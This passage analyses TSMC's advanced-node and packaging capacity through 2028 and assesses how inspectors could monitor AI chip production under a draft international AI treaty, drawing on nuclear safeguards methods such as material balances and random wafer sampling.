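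A wafer made in Arizona may still go to Tainan for packaging. Tom's Hardware expects AP8, a packaging plant there that TSMC converted from an old LCD factory, to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. That is about 60 percent of the capacity Epoch AI estimates for all of TSMC's CoWoS lines at the end of 2025. A second logic site in Arizona therefore reduces the world's dependence on Tainan by less than the count of fabs suggests.

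The dependence on Taiwan is only partial. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC has outsourced some CoWoS work to packaging companies such as Taiwan's ASE and the American firm Amkor. NVIDIA turned to Amkor to package H200s for China after news that export licenses would be available. Intel offers a competing method called EMIB, which Amazon and Google are adopting to different degrees for Trainium and the TPU. These alternatives could package dies from Arizona without using a TSMC plant in Taiwan, but they are still small compared with TSMC's lines.

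TSMC has little reason to keep packaging to itself. When an analyst asked in July 2026 about competition from EMIB, TSMC's C.C. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed the alternative because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues had judged that CoWoS was "tight but easing" and that 3 nm wafers were the main constraint. They also thought TSMC was planning its packaging to match its wafer supply, in which case both would stay tight.

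In the same call, TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, which brings its total there to $265 billion. The money is for packaging plants and several logic fabs at 2 nm and below. Wei expected four or more new fabs and packaging plants in total, but declined to give a schedule because it depends on the market. Until one of the packaging plants opens, TSMC can't turn its Arizona wafers into finished AI chips in the state.

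### AI chips move to 3 nm

The treaty's estimate is for the 5 nm node, which AI chip designers are now leaving. NVIDIA's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, uses 3 nm, as do the TPU v7, Trainium3 and MI350. Google will also use 3 nm for the TPU v8. AMD's next chip, the MI400, will have computing dies at 2 nm and other logic dies at 3 nm, so making it will require wafers from at least two TSMC sites.

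The chips that work alongside accelerators are also moving to 3 nm. NVIDIA uses it for its Vera central processor and the switch chips that link Rubin processors. Chiam and colleagues estimate that accelerators, their host processors and networking chips together take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, and they forecast 86 percent for 2027.

This greatly changes what can be inferred from a plant's output. In 2025, AI accelerators used at most about 17 percent of the world's five-nanometer wafers. AI is forecast to use six out of seven 3 nm wafers in 2027, though the two shares aren't fully comparable because the newer one includes host processors and networking chips. Even so, if the forecast is right, a limit on 3 nm wafers in 2027 would fall mainly on AI, which was never true of the five-nanometer node.

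AI chip production can grow without any new plant. Phone makers are due to use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that redirecting a quarter of those would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, if the buyers could also get the memory and packaging. They think phones are the most likely source of extra wafers, because high memory prices are raising the cost of handsets and reducing demand.

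The older node is still important. Chiam and colleagues expect NVIDIA to ship more Blackwell than Rubin chips in 2026 because Blackwell's supply chain is more mature. It is less clear whether most AI chips in 2026 use the five-nanometer node, since Google, Amazon and AMD have all started selling 3 nm chips in quantity. Each Rubin also has more computing power than a Blackwell, so five-nanometer chips could still make up most of NVIDIA's units but no longer most of the computing power sold. By 2027 the first half of the treaty's claim will very probably be out of date.

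### What TSMC's 2026 results show

TSMC's revenue shows the same shift between nodes. In the first quarter of 2026, 5 nm accounted for 36 percent of wafer revenue and 3 nm for 25 percent. By the third quarter, 3 nm had overtaken 5 nm, with 33 percent against 28 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). The share of 2 nm rose from 3 to 8 percent in one quarter, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* reports.

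A falling share doesn't mean that TSMC is making fewer five-nanometer wafers, because its total revenue grew by 30 percent between the first and third quarters. Wafers brought in $103.7 billion of its $122.4 billion of revenue in 2025, or about 85 percent. If that proportion also held in 2026, revenue by node was roughly as follows:

| Quarter of 2026 | 5 nm share | 5 nm revenue | 3 nm share | 3 nm revenue | 2 nm share | 2 nm revenue |
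|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | $11.0 billion | 25% | $7.6 billion | not reported | not reported |
| Second | 33% | $11.2 billion | 30% | $10.2 billion | 3% | $1.0 billion |
| Third | 28% | $11.1 billion | 33% | $13.1 billion | 8% | $3.2 billion |

Five-nanometer revenue hardly changed. At $17,500 per wafer, $11.1 billion is about 630,000 wafers, slightly more than TSMC made in the third quarter of 2025. If TSMC had raised its price by 5 percent, the number would be closer to 600,000. Either way, the five-nanometer plants seem to have been about as busy in the autumn of 2026 as a year before. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) notes a clear fall in the N5 family's share. By this estimate, the share fell because all the growth came from 3 nm and 2 nm.

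### Converting old lines and building new ones

TSMC has more orders for 3 nm chips than it can fill. Chiam and colleagues expect its 3 nm lines to run at more than 100 percent of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. It can't add machines because it has no clean-room space for them, and Chiam and colleagues think new buildings will not end the shortage for about two years. TSMC's existing five-nanometer phases are among the few clean rooms it can use sooner.

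That is why TSMC is converting five-nanometer tools in Tainan to 3 nm. The conversion is fairly cheap, according to Tom's Hardware, because N3 reuses 85 to 90 percent of the tools for N5. But a converted line may make fewer wafers than before. By WikiChip's estimates, the first version of N3 has 25 EUV layers and N5 has 14. If EUV machines were the limit and TSMC added none, a line that made 100 N5 wafers could make only 56 first-version N3 wafers. The later N3E needs far fewer EUV layers, so the real loss should be smaller.

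TSMC has not said how many N5 phases it will convert, or whether it will convert whole phases. It has been making its N5 and N3 equipment more alike so that it can plan capacity for the two nodes together. At some point it may no longer make sense to call a building in Tainan an N5 or an N3 phase, and an outsider would need to know what each building made in a given month to classify it.

Three new 3 nm plants are also on the way:

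- **Tainan:** TSMC plans volume production in the first half of 2027, in a new fab within its existing cluster.
- **Arizona:** The second phase of Fab 21 is due to start in the second half of 2027. TSMC is now installing the equipment.
- **Japan:** TSMC first planned its second fab in Kumamoto for a 7 nm-class process but has switched it to 3 nm, with volume production in 2028.

The Japanese plant is the least certain. Tom's Hardware lists its construction as stalled, but in July 2026 TSMC said its plan for all three plants was going well, and Wei said the company was trying to bring up the new fab in Japan as fast as possible. TSMC's date better reflects its intentions, but if construction has stalled, there is little room for further delay before that date slips.

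TSMC began high-volume 2 nm production in the fourth quarter of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the first stage of the ramp involves three fab phases, two at Fab 20 in Hsinchu and one at Fab 22 in Kaohsiung. Two more phases in Kaohsiung are due to join them in the second half of 2026, and a fourth Kaohsiung phase will follow. Tom's Hardware estimates that 2 nm capacity will reach about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC plans to increase capacity by 70 percent a year through 2028, which would bring it to about 260,000 wafers a month.

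Arizona should eventually make 2 nm chips as well. Wei said in October 2025 that TSMC was preparing to bring the node there sooner than planned and was close to securing more land, according to TrendForce (2025). The third phase of Fab 21 is under construction for that purpose, but Tom's Hardware gives its production date only as "later this decade". A14, the node after 2 nm, is due in 2028, and TSMC is building a new site for it in Taichung.

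News reports on TSMC's expansion give much larger plant counts. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) reports about 20 factories under construction worldwide, and Hardwareluxx puts 13 of them in Taiwan. Both totals include more than AI logic plants. TSMC said in July that its 13 Taiwanese projects included packaging plants, and the worldwide total may include its fab in Dresden, Germany, which will make older kinds of chips for cars and industry. Toyo Keizai also reports that TSMC is considering a site in Texas, but according to Hardwareluxx, the company has not confirmed this.

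### The count in late 2026 and in 2028

The table below covers TSMC only. The figures for 2028 assume that every plant opens on schedule.

| Node | Sites in late 2026 | Phases in late 2026 | Sites by the end of 2028 | Phases by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 2 (Tainan, Phoenix) | 5 | 2, or 1 if TSMC converts all its Tainan lines | 5 at most |
| 3 nm | 1 (Tainan) | 4 | 3 (Tainan, Phoenix, Kumamoto) | 7, plus any converted from 5 nm |
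| 2 nm | 2 (Hsinchu, Kaohsiung) | 3 to 5 | 2, or 3 with Phoenix | 6 or 7 |
| A14 | none | none | at least 1 (Taichung) | at least 1 |

In late 2026 TSMC can make five-nanometer or more advanced chips at four sites with 12 to 14 phases. By the end of 2028 it should have six sites with about 19 or 20 phases, regardless of how conversions divide them between 5 nm and 3 nm. An agreement covering AI chips on all these nodes would then require monitoring two to three times the number of sites in the treaty's estimate for one node, not counting Samsung, Intel or any plant in China.

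AI chips are moving to the 3 nm node, though, and for now only one plant makes them there, fewer than the treaty's two or three. Until the second phase in Arizona starts production in the second half of 2027, every 3 nm wafer for Rubin, Trainium3 and the TPU v7 will come from Fab 18 in Tainan.

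## 2023 to 2026: proposals to monitor chip production

So few plants make AI dies that inspectors there could in principle count nearly every new AI chip. Researchers have proposed such inspections since 2023, mostly by adapting methods from nuclear inspection. No government has agreed to them, though the United States already collects self-reported data from foundries.

### From nuclear inspection to a draft treaty

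Proposals to monitor chip production are usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each country declares what material it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find.

Governments that agree to limit the training of large AI models would need to know who owns AI chips, so Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an international directory of owners. To fill it, a consortium of governments would count chips on the production lines of advanced fabs, for example with continuous video of key machines. The consortium would then track the wafers and dies to the packaging plants and on to the buyers. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible.

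Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, worked out the inspections in more detail, as an illustration of what is possible rather than a recommendation. He considered three ways to make chips secretly:

- **A declared fab reports too few chips.** Inspectors would put instruments on its machines or power supply, track its purchases of materials and monitor its exits.
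- **A declared fab runs extra machines.** Inspectors would search for them and compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms.
- **A country builds a secret fab.** Other countries would use satellites, suppliers' sales records and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the broader case for controlling chips. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, and only a few companies can make them. The measures they discussed included an international registry of AI chips. The 19 authors disagreed about which measures were desirable, and they warned that controls could expose commercial secrets and concentrate power.

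*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) included fab visits among ten ways to check compliance. Inspectors would estimate the most chips a fab could make from its floor area and number of lithography machines. They would also check sample chips, some of them half-finished, for any circuits that an agreement required, such as ones that report how a chip is used. Scher and Thiergart gave a further reason to start at the factory. AI developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several data centers, so finding the largest data centers may not be enough.

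*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of measures to monitor or halt chip production. It gives fab inspections a medium rating, meaning that they still need significant work. Shutting down a fab under outside verification gets a high rating, because satellite images and electricity use can show that a plant has stopped. One plan the paper describes is therefore a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. Rival countries could each check compliance for themselves. The simplest way to enforce the moratorium would be to close the five-nanometer lines, but this would be very costly. AI used at most about 17 percent of five-nanometer wafers in 2025, so closing the lines would have stopped about five other wafers for every AI wafer.

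### What Article VI of the draft treaty requires

The three went on to help write the draft treaty from which the estimate of two or three plants comes. It would let AI chip production continue under monitoring. Article VI, on production, has these main rules:

- Monitoring covers logic dies, HBM, testing, packaging and assembly, and follows each chip until someone installs it in a declared data center.
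- A plant where tracking isn't possible must stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body approves its monitoring.
- Members can normally sell AI chips to one another, with tracking. Sales of equipment for making AI chips need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China.
- The treaty presumes that sales of either to non-members will be refused.
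- The Council may cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, so that no country can stockpile enough to leave the treaty and quickly build a dangerous system.

Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep making new ones. Otherwise, a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

Article VI leaves the definition of an AI chip, the list of plants and the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. It therefore requires monitoring without specifying what inspectors would do inside a fab. Other proposals have the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight of them, of which six include tracking of chip production but only three include fab inspections.

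### What inspectors could check at a fab

An inventory of machines is the easiest check, but it gives only a rough upper limit on output. One EUV machine running nonstop at its nominal speed could process about 110,000 N5 wafers a year, assuming 14 EUV layers per wafer. A higher light dose might halve that. The difference for a single machine, 55,000 wafers a year, is twice the number needed to make a million H100s.

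Machine logs are more precise. If every N5 wafer needs 14 EUV exposures, dividing the logged exposures by 14 should give roughly the number of wafers the fab reports. The match won't be exact because fabs sometimes strip a badly printed layer and expose it again. Inspectors could also compare the result with how many blank wafers the fab bought and how many finished ones it shipped.

Each chip design needs its own set of masks, so the masks a fab uses show which chip it is making. Inspectors could register every set and record when a machine loads it. They would also have to monitor TSMC's own mask shop, which could otherwise produce an unregistered set.

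Finished wafers then go to a packager, which may be another company in another country. Inspectors could seal the wafer carriers at the fab and have the packager confirm the seal numbers and wafer counts on arrival. Without this step, an accurate count at the fab would not show where the dies went.

### Telling AI dies from phone chips

Scher and colleagues write that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. This is true of finished accelerators, but HBM is added only after the wafer leaves the fab.

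Die size is enough to identify many AI chips. A wafer has about 63 sites for dies as large as the H100's and about 730 for dies as large as Apple's A14, a difference that a camera could detect. Size doesn't identify every AI chip, though. The computing dies in AMD's MI300X measure about 115 square millimeters, not much more than the A14's 88. They also have no direct connections to HBM, because those are on the 6 nm dies underneath.

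Large dies can also be harmless, since server processors, network switches and graphics processors for games can all be several hundred square millimeters. Inspectors would therefore need a declaration of each design's purpose and would have to check some dies against it under a microscope. An AI die should have large areas of repeated multiplier circuits, while a phone processor has a much smaller area of these beside its camera, graphics and other blocks.

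### A material balance for AI dies

Nuclear inspectors compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves it or remains inside. The same can be done for dies. Suppose a fab processes 27,000 wafers of H100-sized dies, about enough for a million H100s:

27,000 wafers × 63 sites = 1,701,000 die sites

If 60 percent of the dies work, the fab has about 1,021,000 good ones. If it reports a yield of 55 percent, it has to account for only about 936,000, and its records list the other 85,000 working dies as scrap.

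Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the treaty's upper limit for a training run, 10²⁴ operations. If 85,000 H100s worked together just as efficiently, they would reach it in a little over three hours.

A gap of this size wouldn't prove that anyone had taken dies. Yields change from week to week, and an average can be wrong for innocent reasons. Operators of nuclear plants have the same problem and report a figure called "material unaccounted for." It is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material stays in pipes and equipment. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than these causes would explain.

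The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. At plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, it expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 percent. For a plant that separates 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Because measurement alone can't rule out a diversion, the agency also relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

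For AI, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. He based this partly on a 2022 Google model that used 6,000 chips for two months. Chips have become much faster since then, so the lower end of his range is the safer target.

The accuracy this requires depends on how often inspectors are willing to be wrong. If they accept a false alarm 5 percent of the time and want to catch 95 percent of diversions, the number of diverted dies must be about 3.3 times the standard error of the balance. For the 1.7 million sites in the example, the permitted error is:

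- 10,000 / 3.3 ≈ 3,000 dies, or 0.18 percent of the sites
- 100,000 / 3.3 ≈ 30,000 dies, or 1.8 percent of the sites

To catch the smaller diversion, inspectors would have to know the yield to within about 0.2 percentage points. Outsiders' estimates are far less precise. Depending only on which plausible assumptions they make about faulty blocks, the H100's estimated yield ranges from 44 to 78 percent.

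Inspectors can avoid the problem by counting the rejected dies instead of estimating the yield. Unlike plutonium in a tank, which has to be measured, each die is a separate object with a known place on its wafer. Inspectors should be able to account for every die site on a wafer as a shipped die, a destroyed die or a die in stock. The treaty already has a similar rule for finished chips, which count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. In the example, about 680,000 rejected dies would have to be destroyed under supervision, many of them at the packager, where the wafers are cut. The rule is also useful because some rejects are still usable. An H100 die with 100 working blocks is below NVIDIA's standard of 132 but still has about three quarters of the computing power.

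### Wafers that never enter the AI account

Even a perfect count of declared AI dies would miss AI wafers that a fab recorded as phone wafers. At 37.8 good dies per wafer, 10,000 dies take 265 wafers. TSMC made about 576,000 five-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025, so 265 hidden wafers would be less than 0.05 percent of that quarter's output. They would occupy one EUV machine for about 21 hours.

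Inspectors could find them by checking wafers at random. Baker gives a formula for the number of items to check, which for wafers becomes

wafers to check = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

where p is the desired chance of finding at least one hidden wafer, M is the number of hidden wafers and N is the total. For a 90 percent chance of finding one of 265 among 576,000, inspectors would have to check about 5,000 wafers a quarter. That is 55 a day, or 11 for each of TSMC's five buildings. If the fab were hiding 100,000 dies, about 500 checks a quarter would be enough.

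This seems manageable, especially if inspectors rely mostly on cameras. But it works only if every wafer passes a point where inspectors can select it. Guarding the exits would be difficult because the 265 wafers weigh about 34 kg and fit into 11 standard carriers, so a small van could take them away. By contrast, inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

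### Comparing the control points

A government could also act at a step before or after the fab. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of AI's share of production in 2025 and of the time between manufacturing steps.

| Control point | Firms | AI's share of output | Time until the supply of new AI chips stops | Harm to other products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 (ASML) | No direct figure; about 10% of the 3 to 5 nm wafers made with them | Years, since installed machines keep working | High |
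| Logic fabs | TSMC for nearly all leading AI dies; Samsung and Intel have similar processes | About 10% of 3 to 5 nm wafers | About 10 weeks if the fab holds back finished wafers, longer if it only stops starting new ones | High if a plant closes, low if only AI designs stop |
| HBM plants | 3, plus CXMT in China | About 90% by value | About 8 weeks, plus any stockpile | Low if ordinary memory continues |
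| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC; also ASE, Amkor and Intel | About 87% of CoWoS | About 8 weeks | Low |
| Finished chips | NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and some smaller designers | 100% | At once for unsold chips | Very low |

HBM and packaging are better points at which to stop or slow production than the fab was in 2025. A halt there would take effect slightly sooner and disrupt the supply of phones and computers far less. An inspector at a packaging plant can also see the logic dies and HBM together, which leaves little doubt about what the product is.

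HBM records could also reveal false yield reports. The 85,000 hidden H100 dies would need 6.8 million gigabytes of HBM, the amount in 35,000 B200s. Anyone hiding the dies would have to obtain that memory and package it without either step appearing in the records.

But packaging is easier to move than wafer production. Shavit noted in 2023 that the plants that process wafers after they leave the fab were less concentrated than fabs. TSMC already sends some packaging work to other companies. HBM controls also have a gap because designers can use other memory, as Huawei does in the Ascend 950PR.

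Stockpiles are another weakness, since Huawei could still package its stored TSMC dies after the orders stopped. If inspectors watched only the known packaging plants, they would miss dies that went to a secret one. Fabrication is the hardest step to copy, so a complete count of dies at the fab limits what any secret packaging plant can do. It is probably best to identify and count AI chips at packaging and use fab records to check that no dies are missing. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest that monitoring start with HBM, logic dies and all later steps, along with key inputs such as EUV machines.

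The fab will also become a better control point if AI takes up most of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2027, as SemiAnalysis forecasts.

Checks on finished chips work best with a complete production count, because inspectors can discover that a reported chip is missing but can't detect chips that were never reported. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors visit data centers, compare serial numbers with those reported to the US export control agency, and take photographs marked with the time and place. It also recommends checking the credentials of company representatives, because in one case a defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

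### Will production stay concentrated?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that time is running out to introduce such controls while the small number of manufacturers makes them practical. He is most concerned about devices built into chips to measure or limit their use. These take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so if work began in 2026, they would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034.

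Fab inspections can begin before those devices are available. TSMC's new sites would require more inspectors but would still have the same owner. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that a secret fab for leading AI chips isn't feasible today. If dangerous AI systems came to need fewer or simpler chips, a small secret fab might become possible, but it would still be easier to find than the data center using its chips.

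The treaty would also slow the spread of newer nodes directly, because Article VIII restricts research on better ways to make AI chips. Phone and computer makers use the same processes, so the restrictions would affect them too. Article VI's low impact on other products depends on telling AI chips from other chips, and it is much harder to separate AI research from other research when both kinds of chip use the same process.

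### Chips already in use

Production monitoring does not cover chips that companies already have. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Satellites can reliably detect data centers with about 10,000 or more H100 chips but may miss smaller ones.

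Under the treaty's separate rules for existing chips, members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. Some clusters would probably remain hidden, but they would matter less if chip production kept growing. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. If monitoring began at the start of such a period, 90 percent of the computing power at the end would come from monitored chips. The argument is weaker under a tight production cap, because old chips would then remain a larger share of the total.

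### Consent from Taiwan and the companies

Inspectors can't enter a fab without permission, and Shavit stresses that his system needs the continuing consent of everyone it monitors. For AI chips, it would need consent above all from Taiwan and TSMC. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and many international bodies don't admit Taiwan as a state. Taiwan also has good reason to refuse Chinese inspectors inside TSMC's fabs, because they would be a security risk.

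Nuclear inspections in Taiwan offer a precedent for handling the legal problem. Taiwan isn't a member of the IAEA, but the agency inspects its nuclear facilities under agreements that involve the United States. Under a similar arrangement, inspectors could come from countries that both sides accept, and their instruments could send the same data to each government. The United States also has considerable influence over TSMC, which can't run an advanced fab without American technology.

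Shavit suggests that chipmakers could benefit too, because reliable monitoring might persuade governments to lift sales bans. This is an incentive for NVIDIA, which has lost much of its Chinese market. The incentive is weaker for TSMC, which in 2026 has more orders for its newest nodes than it can fill.

### Trade secrets and lost production

Fabs keep yields and machine settings secret, and their customers' mask designs are just as valuable. An inspector with full access could learn how NVIDIA and AMD lay out their chips and how TSMC makes them. This information would greatly help SMIC.

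Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only as much access as they need to detect a violation. Counting shipped and destroyed dies would help, because inspectors could then check the totals without relying on the fab's explanation of its yield. Anyone who saw all the counts could still work out the yield, so the instruments might have to report only whether the totals match. To identify masks, inspectors could store a short code calculated from the design file. The code would change if anyone altered the design, but it would not reveal the circuit.

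Baker argues that countries have accepted comparable risks before, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The comparison is less reassuring for a company, because each superpower received the same kind of information in return, whereas TSMC would have little to learn from SMIC.

Nuclear-style inspections could also be very expensive at a fab. Taking inventory at a large nuclear facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days, usually with the plant shut down. TSMC's five-nanometer lines earned about $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $120 million a day, so a 7-to-14-day shutdown would cost roughly $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion in revenue. Baker estimates that inspections would be affordable, but assumes that inspectors can check output without interrupting production. Monitoring would therefore almost have to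 rely on continuous counting by cameras and machine logs.

### If Chinese plants stay outside

Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website omits this caveat. The treaty assumes that China will join and help lead it, in which case the same rules would apply to SMIC. Inspectors there would also have to track DUV machines, because SMIC makes its AI dies without EUV.

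If China stayed out, monitoring would still cover most new computing power for now, because Huawei's output is much smaller than NVIDIA's. But an agreement that only counted chips elsewhere would not stop China from expanding, and one that capped production would make China's share grow faster. Other countries would probably not accept such a cap for long.

Chinese membership would not remove the risk of hidden production either. Baker found no case in which a country tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's full inspections. The agency's failures were at plants that countries had never declared. It has investigated such sites in four countries, and it learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies. A secret advanced fab would be harder to build than most of those sites, but finding one would probably also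 depend on satellites, suppliers' records and informants, because inspectors would see only the plants on their list.
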